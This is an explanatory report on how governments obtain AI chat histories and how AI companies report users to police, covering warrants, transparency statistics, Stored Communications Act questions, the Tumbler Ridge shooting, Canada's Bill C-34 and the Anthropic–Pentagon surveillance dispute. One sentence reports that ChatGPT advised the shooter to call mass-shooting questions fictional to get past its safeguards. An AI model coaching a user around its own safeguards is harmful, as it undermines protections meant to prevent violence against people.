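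The replies made a false match very unlikely. Many people might ask ChatGPT what Sherlock Holmes would make of a character from *Star Trek*, but it usually words its answer differently each time. Pfefferkorn (2026) points out in *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement* that HSI's affidavit devoted five pages to the replies.

HSI had this text only because the suspect pasted it into a chat with an undercover agent. Police investigating a smashed window at a protest would have no such text, so they would have to search for a topic or guess a phrase.

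Pfefferkorn therefore called the warrant a "harbinger". She compared OpenAI with Google, which received far more geofence and keyword warrants once investigators learned that it would answer them. She asked whether prosecutors would look for a friendly judge to approve a broader search, and whether OpenAI would fight a warrant based on prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status. She also asked whether OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's ties to the Trump administration would affect how the company responds to federal demands. Damien Diggs, a former US attorney, expects "a lot more warrants" like the Maine one, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025).

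There is no publicly known dragnet search of AI chats, meaning one that covers everyone who typed a phrase or raised a topic. Abdalla reports that the Global Network Initiative still used the Maine case as its example when it discussed reverse searches of AI prompts in November 2026.

That is only moderately reassuring, because courts can keep such demands secret for years. In 2023 the Justice Department demanded that Google identify hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before somebody planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google had complied with earlier warrants in the case but fought this one as "grossly overbroad", arguing that it would expose innocent people to scrutiny over political searches. Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) made the dispute public in June 2026. An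 equally broad demand to an AI company in 2026 could stay secret for as long, until 2029.

### Chats of known suspects

In most of the other public cases, the police had a suspect before they found the chats. Prosecutors in the Palisades fire case in Los Angeles alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT, "Are you at fault if a fire is [lit] because of your cigarettes". The question alone doesn't show whether he was an arsonist preparing an excuse or a worried smoker.

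An FBI stalking case led to the first known warrant for Grok prompts. Agents searched the home of a man accused of harassing a woman's husband with threats and false reports. He admitted to using AI, and his browser history pointed to Grok. In January 2026 the FBI got a warrant for his conversations and received prompts that had produced about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife, according to Court Watch's *FBI got Grok to hand over prompts used to create nonconsensual porn*. He allegedly also used Grok to write a complaint about the husband to his employer.

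Investigators can often obtain AI conversations without going to the AI company. In one vandalism case, the suspect gave police his passcode and permission to search his phone, where they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. When FBI agents searched the home of the businessman Bradley Heppner in November 2025, the material they took included about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude, according to a court opinion published by Reason (2026). His lawyers said he had the conversations after receiving a grand jury subpoena. A person who has been subpoenaed might well ask an assistant questions he would otherwise ask a lawyer.

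Two Florida cases involve killings. Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* describes an affidavit alleging that a man asked ChatGPT about putting a body in a dumpster days before two graduate students disappeared. The court record for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University includes more than 200 AI messages, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The Florida Attorney General announced that prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after reviewing the gunman's chat logs. Stored chats can therefore create legal trouble for the company as well as the user, which gives the company a reason to store less or to report users sooner.

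None of these prosecutions was for political activity. The demands for AI conversations in these cases are much more like ordinary searches of email and phones than like the FBI's name checks on people who had sent President Johnson telegrams about Vietnam.

### What the companies' figures show

OpenAI publishes its figures every six months. A request can cover more than one account.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | Content requests fulfilled | Accounts in those disclosures |
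|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| January–June 2025 | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 62 | 84 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | not given | not given |

OpenAI received 37 government requests of all kinds in the first half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026, about 21 times as many. Between the last two six-month periods, content requests roughly doubled and non-content requests almost tripled.

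The totals are still very small. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the 75 content requests in that half-year amount to about one for every 11 million users. By comparison, Meta received 374,516 government requests across all its services in the first half of 2025, according to Voronoi.

The account figures are better evidence about dragnets than the number of requests. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to 62 requests:

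- 84 accounts ÷ 62 requests ≈ 1.35 accounts per request

For the same months of 2024, OpenAI reported 10 requests covering 17 accounts, or 1.7 accounts per request. So the number of requests has grown quickly, but the typical request does not cover more accounts than before.

OpenAI did not hand over the chats of thousands of people under an ordinary criminal demand in that half-year. Its 62 disclosures of content covered 84 accounts in total, so if each covered at least one account, the largest could have covered at most 84 − 61 = 23. OpenAI also disclosed non-content data, which would include a list of names, for 307 accounts in response to 146 requests. By the same calculation, the largest of those disclosures could have covered at most 307 − 145 = 162 accounts. These limits can't be calculated for early 2026, because OpenAI's summary omits the number of accounts.

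The figures also count the accounts OpenAI disclosed, not those it searched. The Maine warrant probably added one account to the total, even if OpenAI had to check a vast number of chats to find it.

In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests and 65% of non-content requests, but only one of ten emergency requests. The low emergency figure is encouraging, since no judge reviews those requests. But OpenAI does not explain why it disclosed no data for the other nine, and in some cases it may have had no matching data.

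Anthropic reported no government requests for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests covering eight accounts and provided data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts and provided data for seven of those requests. In addition, it received seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts while agencies sought legal orders.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to publish separate figures for government requests about their AI assistants. Microsoft reports receiving 190 requests worldwide about business customers in the second half of 2025 and disclosing content in response to 45 of them, but these figures are not specific to AI. The FBI's warrant to xAI became known through an affidavit rather than a published count.

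### What the figures leave out

American law allows companies to report national security demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 demands for late 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. Anthropic reported 0 to 99 for each, but only for 2024, because it publishes these figures with a one-year delay. Both companies' ranges include zero, so either may have received no demands.

If OpenAI's reported range is accurate, national security orders made it hand over data from at most 249 accounts in that half-year. That number could rise quickly, because a single request can cover many accounts. In the first half of 2025, Apple received between 500 and 999 foreign intelligence requests for content, covering at least 75,500 accounts. That is an average of at least 75 accounts per request, compared with 1.35 in OpenAI's criminal cases.

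The ordinary figures are also published late. In late July 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed reports on government requests only through the second half of 2025, although the same page already gave the number of accounts it had banned in the first half of 2026.

Neither company separates requests by country, so the totals don't distinguish a demand from police in Ohio from one by a government that jails its critics. Pfefferkorn said in her 2026 lecture that American companies may choose to give a foreign government non-content data. To get content, the foreign government normally has to go through the US Justice Department and a federal judge, though Britain and Australia can ask companies directly under special agreements. These rules protect a dissident's messages better than the dissident's name and login address, which may be all a hostile government needs.

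The totals also exclude chats that police take from a suspect's phone and demands in civil lawsuits, which OpenAI handles separately (OpenAI, 2026). They also leave out referrals to police, of which OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

### Does the Stored Communications Act protect a chat?

Whether the Act covers AI assistants matters for voluntary disclosure as well as compelled access. The Act generally forbids providers to volunteer the contents of communications, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains. If chats fell outside the Act, a company that wanted to please the government could hand them over without being asked, unless another law or its own promises prevented it.

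Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado, both former federal prosecutors, argue that a ChatGPT prompt can be an electronic communication even if the user is not communicating with anybody, because Congress defined the term broadly enough to include one "even if there is no second party or communicant". In 1986 businesses already sent data to distant computers for storage or processing, and Congress wanted to protect that data. A prompt is also data sent to a distant computer for processing. Pfefferkorn's argument from court rulings on websites supports the same conclusion, and she applies it to an assistant's images and video as well as its text.

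The company must also provide one of the two kinds of service the Act covers. Electronic communication services let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services store or process data for the public. An assistant seems to fit the second description well. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers on a panel agreed that many chatbots probably count as both. The HSI agent in Maine cited the rules for both without choosing between them.

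Even if the Act applies, it may not always require a warrant. Pell and Salgado (2026) warn in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that some interpretations let the government obtain content without one if the user has already opened it or it is more than 180 days old. Because people usually read an assistant's reply as soon as it appears, an exception for opened content would cover nearly every reply in a chat log, and perhaps the prompts too, since the user wrote them.

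*Warshak*, the 2010 email ruling, is the best answer to this problem because it rests on the Constitution, so it applies regardless of what the Act allows. Best Lawyers argues that *Warshak* protects prompts more directly than the Supreme Court's 2026 geofence ruling, which concerned locations. But in May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. The Perkins Coie panel thought the argument for privacy could be weaker for agents and plug-ins, since more companies may have access to the data.

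State courts may also interpret the Act more narrowly than federal prosecutors do. *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) argues that a July 2024 ruling by a California appeals court removed the Act's ban on platforms disclosing their users' messages. It warns that platforms could then sell the messages or, in some circumstances, give them to the government without a warrant.

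On balance, the argument that the Act covers prompts and replies is strong. HSI and the FBI have both acted as though they needed a warrant. That is weak evidence of what the law requires, because OpenAI refuses to disclose content without one anyway.

Coverage under the Act also has a drawback. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the Act's definitions of providers affect which companies Section 702, the foreign intelligence law, covers. An AI company that counts as a provider under the Act may therefore also have to hand over the chats of foreigners abroad when intelligence agencies demand them.

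### What the companies promise

While the law is unsettled, users depend heavily on company policy. In the United States, OpenAI requires a warrant for content and a specified time period for every request. The rules are stricter for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, whose provider is OpenAI's Irish company. Irish authorities need an order authorised by a judge even for account details, which an American investigator can get with a subpoena. Authorities elsewhere generally have to go through the Irish legal system for these users' data.

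Anthropic's policy requires "valid legal process", such as a subpoena or a warrant, but does not say that content always needs a warrant. Its transparency report uses a search warrant as the example of a content demand, so Anthropic's practice may be closer to OpenAI's than the policy suggests. xAI's policy is similarly loose. OpenAI's policy is the clearest of the three about what a prosecutor can get with only a subpoena.

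Anthropic says it may reject requests that are too broad or vague. If an agency wants data about a business customer, Anthropic generally tells it to ask the customer first. A large company with lawyers might welcome the chance to object, but an employee whose chats are in the company's account may be less protected, because the employer can decide to cooperate.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, promises to notify users of a demand, with similar exceptions. OpenAI also promises to tell users once a gag order expires, but by then the government already has the chats. Pfefferkorn asked in 2025 whether OpenAI would challenge a demand itself when a gag order prevented the user from doing so. OpenAI does not commit to this in its 2026 policy.

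## Companies that report their users to the police, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's promise to insist on a warrant does not cover referrals to the police, which it makes on its own initiative. If the Stored Communications Act covers chats, it bars providers from voluntarily disclosing the contents, but makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

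Most reports concern child sexual abuse, which American law requires companies to report. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them on to police. A report may contain the user's details and the illegal material, and OpenAI sometimes files several about one person. American companies mostly set their own rules for reporting threats of violence.

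### From automated flag to police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for violence:

1. Automated systems check what users write and how they behave. They include blocklists, models that sort text into categories, and software that compares files with known illegal ones.
2. When a system flags an account or conversation, a trained reviewer reads the exchange and the conversation around it, and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on.
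3. Staff investigate the few cases that suggest serious real-world harm and rate the risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

Most violations of OpenAI's rules lead at most to a warning or a ban, which the user can appeal. The company does not offer an appeal against a police report or promise to tell the user about one.

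An earlier version of OpenAI's policy already included human review and reporting imminent threats to the police, according to Gizmodo. The dispute since then has been over how much evidence of a plan OpenAI should require before it calls the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Reviewers considered reporting her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report her, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The province has since alleged that staff recommended a report and the company's leadership rejected it, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

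On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI gave that account to the police.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. She said that OpenAI had made its criteria for reporting users to the police more flexible, so that reviewers can find an imminent risk even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria it would have reported the June account. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and regular reviews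 of the thresholds at which the automated systems flag violence.

O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so they may well have changed before the shooting. She did not say whether anyone had reviewed the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have alerted the police to Van Rootselaar while she was still using the second account.

That spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. In September the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California, as survivors and families had already done. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that their case depends on a duty to warn the police, and that no court has ever applied such a duty to an AI company.

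OpenAI was much less willing to show the conversations to anyone examining its own conduct. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI also challenged the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

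On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered their release on 8 December, except for advice on explosives and other weapons. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.

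This conflicts with Pfefferkorn, Pell and Salgado's argument that the Act covers prompts. Corley was deciding whether to seal court papers, and other judges need not follow her. If they do, the Act will not stop OpenAI from sending conversations to the police over matters much less urgent than a threat to life.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced in October that it had made more than 200 referrals to the authorities about possible violence in the third quarter of 2026, and said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Governments had sent it 146 requests for content in the first half of the year, or about 73 a quarter. Even if that rate doubled in the second half, OpenAI would be making referrals more often than governments were asking it for the contents of chats.

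The figure is hard to interpret because, as Rijo points out, OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies involved, or give the number of arrests, the number of threats against specific people, or the total for any earlier quarter. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including referral counts by country.

One of the two cases OpenAI cited as evidence of success is from Brazil. A 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo had been telling ChatGPT for almost two months that he wanted to kill people. According to the police, he planned to kill his eight-year-old son, attack others and then take his own life. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. State police arrested him on 19 June 2026, three days after the ministry contacted them. They believed he meant to kill the boy by 20 June.

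A BBC report carried by InternetUA says officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. The head of the state's cybercrime police said everything the company reported had proved true. The farmer denies meaning to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. The authorities released him after 54 days because of delays in the investigation, according to Manşet Haber's *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (2026). He had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. In September the police were still investigating and he faced no charges.

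His lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's prompts, without ChatGPT's replies. If this is accurate, it is a serious objection. An assistant asks questions and plays along with stories, so a sentence that looks like a plan on its own may be an answer to something ChatGPT suggested. The replies could also make things look worse for him. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, ChatGPT's replies are a central issue because they may show that OpenAI was at fault. There is no evidence that OpenAI withheld the Brazilian replies to protect itself, but a company should not choose which parts of a conversation the police see when the missing parts could show it was at fault.

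A 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded details about her. He received eight years' probation after OpenAI reported him, according to asiae.co.kr's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. In Strasbourg, an elite French police unit arrested a man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News reports that the alert came from the FBI but does not establish how the FBI knew. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a psychiatric history and was hospitalized against his will, which may have been the help he needed or a frightening result of typing a few questions.

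### Looking for 1,000 people in a billion

Any system that looks for rare plots among a huge number of users will mostly flag people who are not planning anything. Suppose an assistant has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. An automated test catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

- 1,000 × 0.99 = 990 correct flags
- 999,999,000 × 0.001 = 999,999 false flags

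Only about one flag in a thousand is correct, even though the test sounds excellent. If the company sent every flag to the police, officers would have to investigate a million innocent people and would probably start ignoring the reports.

Human review changes this greatly. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the real plotters and report 0.1% of the false flags to the police. With looser criteria, they might recognise 99% of the plotters but report 1% of the false flags.

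| | Plotters reported | Innocent people reported |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 990 | 999,999 |
| Strict review | 891 | 1,000 |
| Looser review | 980 | 10,000 |

Under strict review, almost half of the reports are correct, but reviewers dismiss 99 real plotters whom the software had flagged. OpenAI made that kind of mistake with Van Rootselaar. Loosening the criteria catches 89 more plotters but also reports another 9,000 innocent people to the police, or about 100 for each extra plotter. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the innocent people. A phone call from a local officer is a small burden to impose to prevent a murder, but an armed raid or 54 days in custody is a serious one.

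Reviewing the flags would be fairly cheap. At ten minutes each, it would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for 83 people. The larger problem is that company employees would read the private conversations of a million people who had done nothing wrong. Reviewers need context to judge a remark, so they would also see whatever else the person had confided around it. The example covers one round of screening, and a company that screens continuously would keep adding false flags.

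It also assumes that reviewers can usually recognise a plotter. Many users write violent fiction, and some plotters pretend to. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to describe mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical to get past its safeguards. Reviewers will miss people like her if they dismiss everything labelled as a story, and will report novelists if they dismiss nothing.

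OpenAI's actual total is much lower than any in the table, so the company presumably flags fewer people or reviews them more strictly. But it has not published the number of flags or the outcomes of its referrals, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it is wrong.

### Private searches and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so an American company can generally search its own customers' records without a warrant and tell the police what it finds. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look again at what the employees had already seen, but would have needed separate justification for a search that revealed significantly more.

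By the same reasoning, if an OpenAI reviewer reads a threat and sends it to the police, an officer can probably read that passage without a warrant but would normally need one to read the rest of the account. It may matter that a person read the passage first, not just software. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had opened them. Other appeals courts have disagreed.

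This freedom ends when a company searches on the government's behalf. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that required railways to test workers for drugs after serious accidents and allowed some other tests. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to both kinds because the government had strongly encouraged even the optional tests and wanted the results. It then upheld warrantless testing as a reasonable way to protect the public.

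If Congress ordered every provider to scan chats for violent plans, defendants could therefore argue that the government was searching everyone's conversations without suspicion. The argument might fail, as the railway workers' did, but if it succeeded, courts could throw out evidence from the cases the law was meant to help. The federal law on child abuse material avoids much of this risk because it requires companies to report the material they find but expressly does not require them to look for it.

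Oddly, users have more constitutional protection when the law orders a company to scan their chats than when the company does so voluntarily. Protection under informal government pressure falls somewhere in between. If American officials had held a meeting like the Canadian one and OpenAI had then searched more widely, a defendant could cite *Skinner*, but would first have to learn of the meeting.

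### Canada's bill

The federal government introduced its online safety bill in June 2026, four months after the shooting. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a provider should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The test is whether content gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the danger need not be imminent. As introduced, the bill does not make reporting compulsory, and it states that providers are not required to search for harmful content.

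If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the bill would require the assistant to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans. This would be hard to do without automated monitoring. The government could add other measures for such situations by regulation. The bill exempts private messaging on social media but not conversations with chatbots.

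An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to be cautious. That seems likely even where the guidelines are not binding, because a company that ignored them before a shooting would struggle to defend itself in court.

On 5 December 2026 the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). British Columbia has separately asked for a Criminal Code change to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

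The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to alert the authorities when they learn of a likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety, although it is unsettled whether an AI assistant counts as a host. China's reporting rules cover illegal activity in general.

### Who decides what gets reported

The Tumbler Ridge shooting illustrates the case for referrals. OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's account about eight months before she killed eight people, and a human reviewed it, but the company did not alert the police beforehand. Nobody can know whether they would have prevented the shooting. Since 1976, California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, and a company that reads a similar threat should probably have some responsibility too. Unlike a therapist, however,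 the company monitors a billion people to find the dangerous ones.

The main objection is that the same process could be used to report almost any kind of user. OpenAI's rules already prohibit using ChatGPT for "illicit activity" and the destruction of property, so its systems may flag someone who talks about smashing a window at a protest. OpenAI would normally do no more than ban that person, because its criteria for referring users to the police cover only harm to people. It can change those criteria without asking a court or a legislature.

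Canada's ministers had a good reason to press for changes, and OpenAI gave them a list of commitments within two days, without a new law. Another government could use a similar meeting to ask for reports on people planning to block a road or help migrants avoid arrest. American telegraph companies handed over far more in 1945 after a similar request from their government. There is no evidence that anyone has asked OpenAI to report users for political reasons, and the known cases all involve threats of serious violence.

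A statute can provide some protection by limiting reports to threats to life and making changes in reporting public. Bill C-34 would partly do this. Providers would have to tell the Commission how they decide to contact the police, how often they do, which agencies they notify and in what circumstances. To protect investigations, they would have to omit the circumstances from the version they publish. The Commission could therefore find out if companies began reporting a different kind of user, but the public might see only that the number of reports had risen.

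## The American dispute over AI analysis of bulk data, 2026

AI companies also sell their models to governments. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department stopped doing business with the company. They disagreed about what Claude could do with records the government already held or could buy, not about whether the government could read what people tell Claude.

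### What agencies already buy

Many phone apps sell data about their users to brokers, who combine it with other records and sell it to customers including the Defense Department. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil-liberties groups supporting Anthropic, collects evidence of these purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency admitted in a 2021 memo that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data. Military customers also bought location data from a company called X-Mode, which paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. The NSA and several other defence agencies bought internet traffic records that can reveal which websites a person visits.

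The *Carpenter* ruling limits how the government can get location data from a phone company, but the agencies do not think it applies to data that anyone can buy.

Purchased records are often scattered and don't include names. A location trail might show a phone that is at one address at night and in a university laboratory on weekdays, and that was at Saturday's protest for two hours. An analyst could learn from a staff page and a few public posts that the phone belongs to the student with the visa, and browsing records might show that she was reading about deportation. This would be tedious for one phone. A language model could attempt it for every phone at the protest, although some of its matches would be wrong, as some were in the experiments on anonymous forum accounts.

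The purchases that the ACLU and CDT list do not include AI conversations. But a browser extension that copies what is on the screen could sell chats much as the weather app sold locations, and an agency could add any chats it had obtained by warrant. The chats would add the student's own account of why she went, which the other records lack.

Some agencies already use AI in similar ways. According to the same filing, border officials use software to flag drivers whose travel patterns look suspicious, and the State Department uses AI to search online posts for "alleged terrorist sympathies".

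### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the defence department asked the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

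Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

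In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the department's request. He argued that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations only because the law has not caught up with AI, which can turn them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He objected to fully autonomous weapons on more practical grounds, because he thought current models were too unreliable, though such weapons might one day prove necessary. He also pointed out that the department's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

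On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

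### The department's case

Hegseth argued that the military must be able to use a model for every lawful purpose, and that the president and the public, not "unelected tech executives", should decide those purposes. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He says the military faces too much uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

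The most concrete example came from Michael, who told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. This is a serious objection for weapons, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company's approval. It carries much less weight for surveillance, because officials would rarely need a profile of every protester within minutes. Anthropic says that it never wanted a part in operational decisions and that its exceptions covered only broad areas of use.

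The democratic argument is harder to dismiss. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and a company that can veto surveillance for reasons of conscience could also veto something the public badly needs. But this argument is about who should set the limits, and it does not show that the existing legal limits are adequate.

According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". Whether it is illegal depends on what counts as surveillance. Most people would probably call buying location data from millions of phones surveillance, but agencies have treated such purchases as lawful, so a contract for "all lawful uses" would cover analysing the data. Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the Pentagon wanted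 Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of "commercial bulk data on Americans", including locations and web browsing. If that is right, the two sides disagreed over a specific use of AI, whatever they called it.

### Two courts reach different answers

The department had relied on two separate laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had punished the company for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that the designation did not fit the statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The department had suggested that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has it. Lin noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but not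 to threaten Anthropic's other business because it disliked the company's opinions.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government, two to one, in the case about the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), whereas Lin did not believe the government's fear was genuine. The two rulings may otherwise conflict less than they appear to. Lin was impressed that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivering it, while Katsas's concern about design could apply to how the company builds the next one.

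As a result, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

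Even a complete victory for Anthropic in both cases would leave open whether the government may use AI to profile Americans from data it has bought.

### What OpenAI accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which lets the department use its models "for all lawful purposes", with some restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the restrictions at first mentioned only "private information", which could have allowed analysis of data from brokers. After several days of criticism, the parties added a ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", and specified that this rules out deliberate tracking with bought personal data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that the NSA and the department's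 other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use the service.

On paper, this restriction is in some ways stricter than what Anthropic had asked for, because it names purchased data and is not limited to "mass" surveillance. The department may have accepted it from OpenAI because the wording leaves more room than it seems to, or because the department cared less about the restriction than about who was asking for it. Lin's finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic supports the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

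The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are the obvious weak points. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* asks how they apply to Americans whose records appear incidentally in a large dataset. An analyst might search a purchased database for one foreign agent and have the model profile ten thousand Americans in the process, without deliberately monitoring any of them. "U.S. persons" also has a narrow meaning in surveillance law, usually citizens and permanent residents, so the clause probably would not protect the student, who is neither.

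Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said in a discussion of bulk surveillance that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this", according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. That is hard to reconcile with the Defense Intelligence Agency's memo. Her colleague Boaz Barak said the Pentagon had not asked OpenAI to analyse bulk data on Americans, which may be true even if it had asked Anthropic.

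OpenAI also said, in an FAQ quoted by drew337494 in *Perfectly Transparent*, that its contract refers to surveillance laws as they exist today, so a later change in the law could not loosen the limits. This protection does not help where current law already allows the purchase of bulk data.

### The Americans in foreign intelligence files

Anthropic's own position had a large gap. The *Times* reported that the company was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Restore the Fourth, which campaigns against mass surveillance, replied that this material includes messages from the many Americans who write to the roughly 300,000 foreigners the NSA targets under Section 702 of the act. If AI companies count as providers under that law, the material could also include foreigners' chats with AI assistants.

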